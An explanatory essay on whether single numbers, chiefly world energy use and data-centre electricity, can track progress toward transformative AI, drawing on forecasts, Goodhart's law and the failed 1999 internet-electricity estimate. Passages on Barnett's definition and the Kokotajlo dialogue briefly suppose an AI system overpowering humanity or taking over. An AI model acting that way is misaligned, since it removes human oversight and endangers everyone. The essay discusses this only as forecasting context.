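# Whether single indicators such as energy use can track progress toward transformative AI

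## What an indicator of AI progress has to do

Transformative AI (TAI) is artificial intelligence whose effect on the world would equal or exceed that of the industrial revolution. Nobody can observe progress toward TAI directly, so forecasters track things they can observe, such as world energy consumption, world economic growth, the computation used to train a model, and a model's score on a test. A scalar indicator is a single number that forecasters track over time as a proxy for progress toward TAI.

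An indicator such as energy use is appealing because people can check it. Two forecasters who disagree about whether machines understand anything can still use the same electricity statistics to find out, in ten years, whose forecast was closer. It is harder to tell whether those statistics have much to do with their original disagreement.

### Transformative AI, defined by its effect

The term "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defined it as AI that brings about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky wanted to set aside disputes about consciousness and about which human abilities a machine lacks. Under his definition, a system that only sped up science could qualify if the speed-up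 were large enough.

An indicator of progress toward transformative AI has to track progress toward a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, which is a higher bar than most readers suppose. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. The change that followed the industrial revolution was much larger than any brought about by the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. People who talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" usually mean something far smaller.

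Defining transformative AI by its effect doesn't explain how to recognise that effect. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) makes this criticism, saying it is far from obvious what would count as a change comparable to the industrial revolution. Karnofsky had already seen the problem and added a more detailed definition, which any one of several developments would satisfy. One is AI that can do, unaided, everything human scientists do in developing a technology that drives such a transition. Another is AI that can do the work that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or over half of world wages, at roughly the cost of employing people. A third is that a technology built around AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes the main driver of the transition. Karnofsky says this definition still leaves plenty of room for judgment.

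Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, quantified the definition in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, *Forecasting Transformative AI*. She described TAI as software that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. Annual growth would rise from about 2.8 percent to about 32 percent. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* gives her threshold more loosely, as growth of 20 to 30 percent a year in gross world product (GWP), the total value of goods and services the world produces in a year.

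In Cotra's version, the software only has to be capable of speeding up growth this much if people used it wherever it was profitable. It could therefore exist for some time before it affected growth statistics.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) instead defines "transformative AI" by ability, reserving the term for algorithms that let unaided machines perform every economically valuable task better than humans. Cotra's model could qualify as transformative even if it had gaps in its abilities and was somewhat less capable overall than a person. An indicator might track progress toward one of these kinds of AI well and the other badly, so a forecast of "TAI" means little unless the forecaster says which kind it concerns.

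### Three uses of one number

A forecaster can define the arrival of transformative AI as the point when a number crosses a stated threshold. Cotra's tenfold acceleration is one such threshold, and a rise in world energy consumption to 130 percent of an earlier level has been proposed as another. An indicator used this way has to measure something close to the effect that people care about, but it does little harm if it lags behind that effect.

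An indicator can also be used to extrapolate to a date. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a single transformative model, and used the date when somebody could afford that much as a proxy for when TAI would arrive. This method needs both a steady trend and a target level on it, and the target can't be determined from data on the trend alone, even decades of good data.

A number can also trigger a warning or a limit. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) argue for early warning signs because AI's effects on society may be too great to govern after the fact. *Canaries in Technology Mines* proposes finding these signs by asking experts to name milestones in AI progress, mapping which milestones depend on which, and watching the ones that several others depend on. Under a limit, once the number passes a threshold, a developer has to stop or show that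 its safeguards are adequate.

Researchers already have informal warning signs in mind. Interviewers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) asked participants what evidence would considerably change their views, and 22 of the transcripts contain an answer. Coding ability came up eight times, often with the length of the tasks AI can complete. Three answers concerned productivity, and one participant suggested watching for tools that make AI researchers ten times as productive. Two participants mentioned companies keeping their best models to themselves for a competitive edge in research, a sign that would hardly appear in any published series.

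An indicator that suits one purpose may not suit another. World economic growth is a sensible way to define the arrival of transformative AI, because a large economic effect is much of what the term means, but it may be worthless as a warning. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* argues that the point of no return, after which people have lost most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, may come before growth accelerates. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, is an early indicator because a developer knows it before anyone uses the model. But it is a poor way to define arrival, because the largest training run in history could still produce a model that nobody wants to use.

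### Leading, coincident and lagging indicators

Economists call an indicator leading if it moves before the thing it is meant to track, coincident if it moves at the same time, and lagging if it moves afterwards.

LibreTexts' *Leading Coincident and Lagging Economic Indicators* lists building permits among the leading indicators, because a builder normally needs a permit before starting work. Suppose a town issues twice as many permits as usual one spring, more bricklayers are at work by summer, and more families move in a year later. Permits are then a leading indicator of construction in that town, bricklayers' hours are a coincident indicator, and new residents are a lagging one. Someone about to open a hardware shop should watch the permits, but someone planning school places should be more careful with them, since some permits never become houses.

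The United States has for decades had official composite indexes of all three kinds, each of which combines several data series into one. The Department of Commerce compiled them until 1995, when a private research body took over, according to The Conference Board's *Global Business Cycle Indicators Project*.

Economists can find leading indicators of recessions by checking which data series changed direction before past recessions. TAI has never happened, so any claim that a number is a leading indicator of it rests on a theory of how AI progress turns into effects on the world, and that theory can't be tested against past cases.

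One response is to give up early warning and measure effects. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows 12 economic series and deliberately favours direct measures of economic impact over more speculative leading indicators. In its update of July 1, 2026, the lab saw no decisive evidence of transformation. That is useful to know, but it mostly concerns the economy, and AI systems could have advanced greatly that spring without changing the result.

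### From electricity to economic effect

Each indicator of AI progress measures one of several steps between generating electricity and changing living standards. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024) group indicators in roughly this way: resources going in, such as computing power and energy; what the technology can do; and the resulting production, productivity and wages. They add that transformative AI need not begin at a sharp threshold on any one indicator.

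The first part of the chain is simple arithmetic:

*energy used = computation done ÷ computation per unit of energy*

The last part is a simplification, but it separates things that a total runs together:

*economic effect = capability × extent of use × value per use*

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of computation. It comes between energy use and economic effects, and it rises as methods improve. The energy figure alone, or the economic figure alone, reflects several quantities that can move in different directions.

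AI capability can rise substantially without any change in energy use. Suppose a company's AI service gives a billion answers a year. In the second year, the company installs chips that do twice as many operations per joule and runs a model that does twice as much computation for each answer. If we assume for simplicity that capability rises in proportion to computation, capability doubles while the chips use the same amount of energy as before.

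| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per answer | 10<sup>15</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> |
| Operations per joule | 10<sup>12</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>12</sup> |
| Energy per answer | 1,000 joules | 1,000 joules |
| Answers per year | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| Energy per year | 278 MWh | 278 MWh |
| Capability (year 1 = 1) | 1 | 2 |

Capability has doubled, but energy use has not changed. If a better algorithm had doubled capability with no extra computation per answer, the new chips would have halved the company's energy use. Energy use can also rise without progress. If the company had kept its old chips and model but attracted twice as many customers, its energy use would have doubled while capability stayed the same.

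The economic end of the chain can hide just as much. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, work through a version of the second equation with numbers for the start of 2030. In the middle one of their scenarios, AI can affect 30 percent of the economy's tasks, weighted by what employers pay for them. People use it on 40 percent of the occasions when those tasks come up. Each use lowers the cost of the work by 0.45 in logarithmic terms, or about 36 percent. Labour's share of the economy is 0.6. The gain in productivity is then roughly

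0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032,

or about 3 percent. Now halve the extent of use to 20 percent and leave everything else alone. The gain falls to about 1.6 percent, although the AI is exactly as capable as before.

The extent of use can stay low for a long time. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) draws on earlier research by Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, who argued that productivity figures may be weak at first after a new general-purpose technology arrives, because firms must redesign their processes and reorganise work before the gains show. The paper therefore treats companies' use of AI and the electricity demand of data centres as preconditions for a deeper change, not as proof of growth. Some of the delay arises outside firms. Physical experiments and regulatory approval would limit the speed of innovation even with unlimited machine intelligence, according to work by Ben Jones on bottlenecks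 that Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek summarise in *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*.

### Goodhart's law

So far the people who produce the number have had no reason to care what it is, but they will once something depends on it. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when the authorities use them for control. The popular form of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target.

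Building permits would likewise stop predicting construction within a year or two if a government paid towns a bonus for each permit, because towns would issue permits for houses that nobody meant to build. This could happen without anyone cheating in a strict sense, since issuing permits is cheaper than building houses.

AI developers can have reasons to push an indicator up or down. A developer that wants to impress customers has a reason to train its model on material resembling a well-known test, which raises the score more than it raises the model's ability. If an indicator is subject to a limit, developers have a reason to keep it low. For example, if the limit applies to computation used in training, a developer can shift some of that computation to when the model answers questions.

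### Four questions for any proposed number

These considerations reduce to four questions, which apply to energy statistics and chess ratings alike.

1. Does the number measure one thing consistently? Some candidates shift their meaning as the world changes. The share of human tasks that machines can do sounds like a fixed scale, but people take up new tasks as machines take over the old ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that we have probably automated more than 80 percent of the tasks that people performed in 1800.

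2. Does it move early enough? How early is enough depends on the use. A historian deciding when TAI arrived can wait for revised statistics. A legislature that needs two years to pass a law needs more than two years' notice.

3. Is its link to TAI stable? The Stanford lab left out the ratio of capital to output for this reason. The ratio might rise at first, as certain kinds of capital multiply before automation has done much for production, and fall later, once each unit of capital yields more. Neither a rise nor a fall would then have a plain meaning. Energy use has a similar difficulty whenever the efficiency of chips or algorithms changes at an uneven pace.

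4. Can it be gamed? This matters least for a number that forecasters merely watch and most for one that triggers a limit, because a limit gives somebody a reason to move the number. It also matters who controls the figure. One company can alter its own test scores within weeks, while no company can do much about the energy consumption of the world.

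## World energy consumption as a test for transformative AI

The world used about 180,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) of primary energy in 2022. Primary energy is the energy people take from nature, in sources such as coal, oil, gas, uranium, wind and firewood, before they lose part of it in making electricity or motion. Some forecasters have proposed using a steep rise in this total to recognise transformative AI. They reason that machines able to do most human work would soon build many more machines, all of which would need power.

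Matthew Barnett, a forecaster who has worked at the research group Epoch AI, looks for a 30 percent jump in world energy consumption in a single year. Participants in a 2023 dialogue about AI forecasts instead estimated when consumption would be a thousand times greater, regardless of how fast it grew.

### A jump of 30 percent in one year

Barnett posed his test as a question on Metaculus, a website that collects and combines probability forecasts. By December 2024, 39 people had answered *In what year will world energy consumption first exceed 130% of every prior year?* Their combined median was 2082. The middle half of the distribution ran from 2040 to 2196, and they gave a 24.5 percent chance to a date after 2200. The sample is small, and the 156-year range suggests that the forecasters had little idea when this would happen.

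Because the test compares consumption with "every prior year," a recovery from a drop does not count. If a war cut consumption by 40 percent and it then rebounded by 50 percent, the world would still be using less energy than before the war.

Barnett later made the test part of a definition. In Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* (2023), the year of TAI is the first year after 2022 in which any one of these things happens:

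- GWP exceeds 130 percent of its previous yearly peak.
- World primary energy consumption exceeds 130 percent of its previous yearly peak.
- Fewer than one billion biological humans remain alive.

Barnett expects AI's main effect to be the automation of labour, which would speed up growth, so the GWP condition is the central one. He added the energy condition in case AI transformed the world but GDP statistics failed to show it, for instance because statisticians badly mismeasured output. The population condition covers a catastrophe in which an AI system takes over without an economic boom beforehand.

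Using a forecast based mainly on training compute, Barnett gave a 47 percent chance that TAI in this sense would arrive before 2043, with a median of 2045. Any of three events would meet his definition, so his date should be earlier than the Metaculus crowd's. But the 37-year gap probably also reflects different views of AI.

### A thousandfold rise

In *AI Timelines* (2023), Habryka asked three forecasters, Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo (then at OpenAI) and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI, when AI systems would be able to replace 99 percent of the fully remote jobs that existed in 2023. He also asked when "humanity or its descendants" would consume 1,000 times as much energy. He thought both questions were far from perfect measures of AI risk, but good enough to bring out the forecasters' disagreement.

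| | AI could do 99% of remote jobs (median) | 1,000 times the energy (median) | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2027 | 2031 | 4 |
| Cotra | 2036 | shown only on a chart | – |
| Erdil | 2063 | 2177 | 114 |

Erdil's date for the energy test was too late to fit on the chart, so *AI Timelines* gives it in a caption. Cotra's answer appears as a curve with a dotted line at the median, but the text gives no year.

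Kokotajlo's and Erdil's median forecasts were 36 years apart on remote jobs and 146 years apart on energy. Subtracting medians is rough, but it suggests that they also disagreed about how fast machine intelligence would lead to growth in heavy industry. Kokotajlo expected that to take a few years and Erdil more than a century. Erdil has since shortened his forecast for remote jobs from 40 years to 30.

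Erdil's reason in the dialogue was that he generally distrusted arguments with wild conclusions. He could imagine equally compelling stories for and against a thousandfold rise in energy use within 10 or 20 years, and he found it hard to judge between them. Another participant replied that models and debate are a better guide to whether a conclusion is true than how wild it sounds. They then agreed to discuss jobs instead, so most of the argument about energy took place in the comments.

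### Why count energy?

A terawatt-hour is the same quantity in every country and every century, whereas comparing GDP across decades depends on how statisticians adjust for prices and new goods. If AI systems had displaced humanity and were building factories for their own ends, it is unclear what GDP would mean, but the factories' energy use would still be measurable.

Some catastrophes would lower consumption, however. An AI system that killed most people and built little afterwards would never push energy use past a threshold. The 15 forecasters who answered the Metaculus question *What will be global direct primary energy consumption (in terawatt-hours) in 2100?* gave a 13.3 percent chance of a total below 10,000 TWh, less than the world used in 1890. Their forecast doesn't distinguish between causes, but it shows why Barnett needed a separate condition for population.

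Measured energy consumption also depends on how statisticians count sources that burn no fuel, such as wind farms and dams. They can count either the electricity these sources produce or the fuel that a fossil-fuel power station would have burned to produce it, which is about two and a half times as much energy. The figure of 180,000 TWh uses the second method, so it includes about 11,000 TWh for hydropower, although dams generated only a little over 4,000 TWh of electricity. Replacing coal power with solar power would reduce a country's primary energy consumption under the first method but not the second.

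### White, Kardashev and Morris

People measured civilisations by their energy use long before anyone applied the idea to AI. In 1943 the American anthropologist Leslie White argued that culture develops as people harness more energy per head, or as they get better at putting it to work. In simplified form:

*cultural development = energy per person × efficiency of the tools that use it*

The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who was thinking about radio signals from other civilisations, proposed a scale in 1964 that uses total power. A Type I civilisation commanded about as much power as humanity did at the time, a Type II civilisation the output of its star, and a Type III civilisation the output of its galaxy. Carl Sagan later turned the types into a continuous scale and moved Type I far above humanity's level:

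*K = (log₁₀ P − 6) ÷ 10*,

where *P* is power in watts. Consumption of 180,000 TWh a year is an average of about 20.5 trillion watts, or 20.5 terawatts (TW), which gives *K* = 0.73. Barnett's 30 percent jump would raise that to 0.74. A thousandfold rise would raise it to 1.03, so Habryka's question is close to asking when civilisation will reach Type I.

The historian Ian Morris used what he called energy capture, which includes food, to compare societies since the last Ice Age. By his estimates, it rose from about 4,000 kilocalories per person per day to about 230,000 in the richest Western societies by 2000. But energy capture was only one of four components in his index of social development, along with city size, war-making capacity and information technology.

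White and Morris therefore both include factors other than energy, which the tests for transformative AI leave out. This omission matters because AI's main product is information. For example, a better algorithm would count in White's formula but would not be captured by a measure of total energy use.

### What the two thresholds require

Barnett's 130 percent energy test concerns growth within one year, so steady growth of 29 percent a year would never satisfy it. At that rate, world energy consumption would still be almost 13 times as high after ten years and more than 1,000 times as high after 28.

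Annual totals also smooth out sudden changes. If the rate of consumption jumped by half on 1 July and stayed there, that year's total would be 25 percent above the previous year's. The next year's total would be another 20 percent higher, so neither annual increase would reach 30 percent.

A commenter on *AI Timelines* listed estimates of past consumption, from which one can work out the average growth in each period.

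| Period | Consumption at start (TWh) | Consumption at end (TWh) | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1890 | 5,653 | 10,684 | 0.7% |
| 1890–1940 | 10,684 | 22,869 | 1.5% |
| 1940–1960 | 22,869 | 41,814 | 3.1% |
| 1960–1978 | 41,814 | 85,869 | 4.1% |
| 1978–2018 | 85,869 | 172,514 | 1.8% |

The fastest doubling of world energy consumption between 1800 and 2018 took just under 20 years, and consumption rose about thirtyfold over the whole period. This is a problem for the 130 percent test, because the usual definition of transformative AI refers to the industrial revolution, and industrialisation never produced growth anywhere near 30 percent a year. If AI caused another thirtyfold rise in only 50 years, energy use would grow by about 7 percent a year. Most people would call that transformative, but it would not meet Barnett's energy condition.

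A 30 percent jump from the 2022 level is 54,000 TWh, about 130 times the electricity that all the world's data centres used in 2024. This ratio is somewhat inflated because it compares primary energy with electricity. Fossil-fuelled power stations burn about two and a half times as much energy as they deliver, so if they supplied all the data centres, the ratio would fall to about 50. Either way, data centres could hardly produce such a jump by themselves. It would also take a boom in mining, metals, manufacturing and transport.

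A thousandfold rise in energy consumption is about ten doublings, which would take 180 to 200 years at the fastest past pace. Erdil's date of 2177 is sooner than that. It implies average growth of about 4.6 percent a year for 154 years, which is faster than consumption grew between 1960 and 1978, so his forecast is cautious only in comparison with Kokotajlo's. At a steady growth rate from 2023 to 2031, Kokotajlo's date would require consumption to double about every ten months.

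### Physical limits

The commenter who listed the past figures put the probability of a thousandfold rise in energy use within 10 to 20 years below 0.1 percent. A medium-sized or large power plant takes five to ten years to build. The commenter estimated that known reserves of oil, gas and coal would last about 250 years at present rates of use, and therefore three months at a thousand times those rates.

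Sunlight is far more plentiful. It reaches Earth at an average of 342 watts per square metre over the whole surface, or about 174,000 TW, which is about 8,500 times as much power as people use. A thousandfold rise in energy use would therefore take about 12 percent of the sunlight that reaches Earth. One reader calculated a ratio of only about 2,000, which is too low, and then found another source that implied about 8,500.

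Collecting that much solar energy on land would be very hard. According to *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power* (2026), covering all the land on Earth with a particular lightweight solar design would yield about 6,000 TW, roughly 300 times what people use now. The rest would have to come from the oceans, space or nuclear power. Collecting the full amount in space would take about 15 million square kilometres of panels, an area somewhat smaller than Russia, even if the panels were perfectly efficient. Generating it by fusion on Earth would release about 40 watts of heat per square metre of the planet's surface, which is a sixth of what Earth absorbs from the Sun and enough to warm it by roughly 10°C.

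Those who expect rapid growth replied that the critics were extrapolating from human industry. One of them wrote that nobody expects an economy like today's to expand a thousandfold in 20 years. The worry is that a million superintelligent AI systems with a cooperative nation at their command could design an economy that grows much faster. A sceptic answered that AI has no hands. Even with a perfect blueprint for a new kind of power plant, people who need to eat and sleep would first have to build the factories that make the tools.

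Energy payback time makes part of this dispute calculable. It is the time an energy system needs to produce as much energy as it took to build. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and yields 10 megajoules a day, its payback time is ten days. An economy that runs on such panels can't grow faster than the panels can pay for their own replacements, even if everything else is free:

*maximum growth rate = 1 ÷ energy payback time*

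*The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power* applies this ceiling to an economy in which robots and computers do all the work and people consume nothing. With current solar panels, the power sector has a payback time of about 1.6 years. When every other sector has to grow in step, the whole economy can grow at most 0.48 per year, compounded continuously, or about 62 percent a year. That is twice the rate Barnett's test requires, but a thousandfold rise would still take more than 14 years. With today's mix of fuels, the ceiling is higher and the rise would take six years, though carbon dioxide emissions would become vast long before the fuel ran out.

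Kokotajlo's schedule therefore depends on new technology. The same work describes a minimal solar power system, a thin plastic film that robots roll out over the ground and replace after a year. Including storage and 1,000 kilometres of transmission, its payback time is about ten days. Allowing for the energy needed to build the factories and for production delays, the shortest possible doubling time is 16 days, so ten doublings could in principle fit into six months.

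These estimates are upper limits on growth and assume decades of engineering progress. The panels need a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale, and researchers have tested a key battery catalyst for only hundreds of hours. At about 100 TW, or five times present world consumption, the design would use up known reserves of iodine and caesium, although seawater contains more iodine and other cell designs might do without caesium. Robots and computer chips have long supply chains and may limit growth more than energy does.

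Physics doesn't rule out either threshold, although a thousandfold rise would be hard to fit on the planet. Kokotajlo and his critics disagree about whether AI could do decades of engineering in a year or two, and about how long the first generation of robots and factories would take to build. Energy statistics contain no evidence on either question until the building starts.

### Does energy still follow output?

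Energy can stand in for economic transformation only if the two move together. Contucci, Osabutey and Zimmaro (2026), in *A New Lens on the Sustainability of the AI Revolution*, examine the ratio of GDP to energy use. Rearranged, it shows what an energy test leaves out:

*energy used = GDP ÷ GDP per unit of energy*

Contucci and colleagues found that energy use and GDP had an almost linear relation on logarithmic scales between 1965 and 2018. But two quantities that both grow for half a century will usually correlate, even if they grow at different rates, and world GDP per unit of energy has risen continuously for about 40 years. Contucci and colleagues say their data can't separate the effect of better technology from that of a shift toward industries that use less energy.

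This slow drift is enough to make a sharp threshold unreliable. If GWP grew by 31 percent in a year and GDP per unit of energy improved by 2 percent, energy use would grow by about 28 percent. That year would meet Barnett's GWP condition but not his energy condition. The gap between GWP growth and energy growth would be much larger if most of the new output were software, research and entertainment.

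The ratio of output to energy use can also fall. In England and Wales, it dropped from about 0.21 dollars per kilowatt-hour before industrialisation to 0.11 in the early phase, as steam engines spread, and then recovered only to about 0.13. Energy use grew faster than output, so energy was the more sensitive indicator during the original industrial revolution. Italy industrialised later, and its ratio stayed stable. The ratio also did not collapse in Western countries when they adopted electricity and, later, microelectronics.

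Contucci and colleagues think AI may resemble steam. In their view, engineers built steam engines before scientists understood them, and companies are now deploying AI in the same way, for profit and with little regard for how much energy it uses. By contrast, the theory of electromagnetism came before power grids. The analogy is based on one clear case of decline, and early steam engines wasted most of their fuel for reasons that have little to do with computing. If the analogy held, an energy test could give a false alarm. For example, if output grew by 10 percent in a year while GDP per unit of energy fell by 16 percent, energy use would rise by 31 percent.

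### When the number would move

In the comments on *AI Timelines*, a reader asked Kokotajlo why he expected four years to pass between AI that could do almost all remote work and a thousandfold rise in energy use. Kokotajlo answered that AI would first become able to do 99 percent of remote tasks, then to overpower humanity, and then to do 99 percent of all tasks, including physical ones. He thought all three would probably happen in the same year, possibly in the same month, and that AI would actually replace workers throughout the economy later. In this account, the thousandfold rise in energy use comes years after the point of no return, too late to serve as a warning.

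Another commenter tried to turn the forecast into a bet. If consumption rose a thousandfold from 2023 to 2031 at a constant annual growth rate, it would reach 31.6 times the 2023 level by 2027. The commenter offered to pay Kokotajlo €10,000 if consumption in 2027 was above that level, and to receive €10,000 if it was below. Kokotajlo declined. He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as broadly capable as a person, around 2027, superintelligence within a year of that, and a self-replicating robot economy within about three more years. His median for energy use in 2027 was therefore the same as the commenter's. He added that money would be worth much less to him after AGI, so even a bet with a later date would have been a poor one.

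The refusal was reasonable, and it shows a weakness of energy use as a shared test. Two people can disagree about whether the world is three years from superintelligence and still make identical energy forecasts for those three years. They could not learn from the statistics who was right until it was too late to prepare. The main annual compilation of world energy data also appears about six months after the year it covers.

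Even AGI might not trigger Barnett's test. On Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be humanity's energy consumption?* (2024), the median of 19 forecasters was 425,000, which makes sense only in terawatt-hours. That is about 2.4 times the 2022 level. If the whole increase took place in the five years after AGI, steady growth would be about 19 percent a year, well short of the test's 30 percent. But the combined forecast put a 25 percent chance on consumption above 1.65 million TWh, which would require growth of more than 50 percent a year over the same five years.

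Part of the delay comes from hardware. Barnett estimated in 2023 that if AGI software as efficient as a human brain had appeared immediately, all the world's AI chips could have run at most about 10 million human-equivalent workers, compared with a human labour force of about 3 billion. A chip factory takes about three years to build.

World energy demand grew by about 2 percent in 2024. At the end of that period, Cotra wrote in a comment on the dialogue that AI agents had improved almost twice as fast as she had expected on tasks lasting a few hours, and she shortened her forecasts substantially. The energy total could not have prompted that change, because data centres of all kinds accounted for roughly 0.6 percent of the world's primary energy, even assuming fossil fuels supplied all their electricity. If they had used ten times as much, the world total would have risen by about 5 percent.

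## Electricity use as a measure of computing, from 1999 to AI data centres

Data centres use too little of the world's energy for total energy use to show much about AI, so a forecaster might prefer to track only the electricity that computers use. This measure is more direct, but it has misled people before. In 1999, two American writers concluded from the growth of the internet that computers would soon use half of US electricity. Their figures reached investment banks, Congress and a presidential campaign, although researchers soon showed that the figures were several times too high.

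### The forecast of 1999

In an article for *Forbes*, Peter Huber and Mark Mills estimated that the internet used 290 TWh a year, about 8 percent of US electricity, and that all computers and related equipment used about 13 percent. They thought it reasonable to project that half of the grid would power the digital economy within a decade. The article appears in *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (1999), along with emails in which Lovins, an energy analyst, disputed it.

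They knew that chips were becoming more efficient, but argued that demand for computing was growing even faster. For example, they expected a leading 90-watt chip to be replaced in about ten years by a 175-watt one. By their own figures, the new chip would have 67 times as many transistors and run 4.5 times as fast, so it would use far less energy for each operation.

Their method was simple:

*electricity used = number of devices × power of each device × hours in use*

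The estimate depended on their assumptions. They assumed that a home computer and its accessories drew 1,000 watts and that people were online for 12 hours a week, and said this implied about 1,000 kilowatt-hours a year, but it implies 624.

Lovins pointed out that Mills was science adviser to the Greening Earth Society, which sponsored the research and which Lovins called a propaganda arm of a coal association. The connection was a good reason to check the figures, but it didn't show that they were wrong.

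### What the machines actually used

Energy researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, checked them. The table gives the main results from Koomey, Kawamoto and colleagues' *Memo to Skip Laitner of EPA* (1999).

| Equipment | Mills (TWh a year) | Berkeley (TWh a year) | Main corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainframes of large internet companies | 72 | 5.5 | 19.2 kilowatts each instead of 250 |
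| Web servers | 52 | 2.1 | Fewer servers, and 0.3 kilowatts each instead of 1.5 |
| Telephone exchanges | 43 | 4.8 | Electricity per minute of calls instead of a guess per building |
| Office computers | 44 | 7.2 | 200 watts each instead of 1,000 |
| Home computers | 31 | 5 | 200 watts each, for 7 hours a week instead of 12 |

The largest error came from mixing two definitions of a mainframe. Mills took his number of mainframes from an industry count that included any computer costing more than $350,000, but he assigned each one close to the power of Berkeley's new supercomputer, which had cost tens of millions. For web servers, he used a count of websites, although one server can host dozens of sites. The corrections reduced his estimate for the internet to about an eighth of the original figure, or 1 percent of US electricity.

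Mills had defended the figure of 1,000 watts in his original report by arguing that many people left their computers on for at least 50 hours a week, and that in 50 hours a machine drawing 200 to 300 watts would use about as much electricity as a 1,000-watt machine did in 12. The arithmetic is right, but most of those extra hours had nothing to do with the internet, whose electricity use he claimed to be measuring. He had a better case about computers in general, citing a 1995 government survey in which computers in commercial buildings used the equivalent of 4 percent of the national supply. Koomey (2000), in *Rebuttal to Testimony on ‘Kyoto and the Internet’*, gave the Berkeley researchers' own full count, which put all office, telephone and network equipment at about 3 percent, including the electricity needed to make it. Whether the true figure was 3 or 4 percent was open to dispute,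 but both were far below 13 percent.

National statistics supported the same conclusion. US electricity sales grew by 2.6 percent a year from 1985 to 1995 and by 2.1 percent a year afterwards, even though the economy was growing faster and the internet was spreading. Koomey cautioned that settling the matter would take several more years of such data. Slower growth in electricity use for heating or industry could have hidden an increase from computing, so counting the machines provided stronger evidence.

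### Half of the grid

The forecast for the following decade also failed a consistency check. Mills had suggested that total electricity demand would grow by 3 to 4 percent a year. Koomey, Calwell and colleagues (2002), in *Sorry, Wrong Number*, calculated what it would take for computers' share to rise from 13 to 50 percent in 11 years if the total grew by 3.5 percent a year. Computers would have to use more than five and a half times as much electricity, and everything else in the country would have to use over 15 percent less, a fall Mills gave no reason to expect.

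Few people seem to have done this calculation. Koomey and his co-authors found five investment bank reports that repeated the figures with little or no sign that anyone disputed them. A large generator manufacturer considered changing its strategy. Bryce reported that in late September 2000, George W. Bush told a campaign crowd in Michigan that the equipment behind the internet used 8 percent of US electricity.

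By 2010, data centres used about 2 percent of US electricity, according to a study quoted by NASEO, the association of state energy officials. This was far below the half that Huber and Mills had forecast, though their forecast also included desktop computers and factories. Even in 2023, after AI had begun to push up demand, US data centres used 176 TWh, well below the 290 TWh that Huber and Mills attributed to the internet in 1999.

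### Older forecasts of energy use

Energy forecasters had made a similar mistake on a larger scale. In 2000 the United States used about 103 exajoules (EJ) of primary energy, or 29,000 TWh. *What Can History Teach Us* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) compared that figure with forecasts from earlier decades.

| Forecast | When made | Forecast for 2000 (EJ) | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources for the Future, medium projection | 1963 | 141 | 37% |
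| Last official US forecast before the oil embargo | By 1973 | 201 | 95% |
| Revision of the official forecast | 1975 | 172 | 67% |
| Hudson and Jorgensen | 1979 | 168 | 63% |

For decades before 1973, US energy use rose in step with GDP, and forecasters assumed that it would continue to do so. The oil embargo of that year drew attention to efficiency, and energy use stopped tracking GDP. Higher prices don't fully explain the forecasters' errors. Hudson and Jorgensen were roughly right about oil and electricity prices in 2000 but still overestimated consumption by more than 60 percent. Forecasts of this type were accurate only if researchers put in energy prices several times higher than the real ones, probably because the models couldn't represent technological improvements that arose within the economy.

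A 1963 study forecast energy use in 1980 almost exactly, but only because it underestimated growth before the 1973 oil embargo and overestimated it afterwards. By 2000, these errors no longer cancelled out. An indicator of AI progress could have the same problem, since a trend can match reality for a few years even if its assumed cause is wrong.

### More computing with hardly more electricity

Between 2010 and 2018, the world's data centres did far more computing but used only slightly more electricity. *Our article on changes in data center electricity use* (Koomey 2020) summarises a study of this period published in *Science* by Eric Masanet, Koomey and three colleagues. The number of virtual machines, a common measure of how much computing data centres do, rose to 6.5 times its 2010 level, and storage capacity rose 26-fold. Electricity use rose 6 percent, from 194 to 205 TWh.

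Several improvements combined to make this possible:

- **Chips and servers.** The energy intensity of servers fell to a quarter of its earlier level.
- **Virtualisation.** This is software that lets one physical server do the work of several. It cut the number of servers needed for each workload to about a fifth. An idle server still draws a lot of power, so filling one server saves far more than running five that are mostly idle.
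- **Storage.** Drives came to use almost ten times less energy per terabyte.
- **Cooling and other overheads.** Operators measure these by power usage effectiveness (PUE), a data centre's total electricity use divided by what its computing equipment uses. It fell by 25 percent.

Energy use per virtual machine fell by about 20 percent a year. Virtual machines vary in size, so this isn't an exact measure of energy per calculation, but differences in size are unlikely to account for a sixfold increase in computing. Someone who followed only the electricity figures would have thought that computing had changed very little in those eight years.

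Masanet and colleagues thought that existing technology could keep electricity use roughly constant through one more doubling of computing, if companies and governments kept pushing for efficiency. At the pace of the previous eight years, that doubling would take only about three years.

### The 2020s

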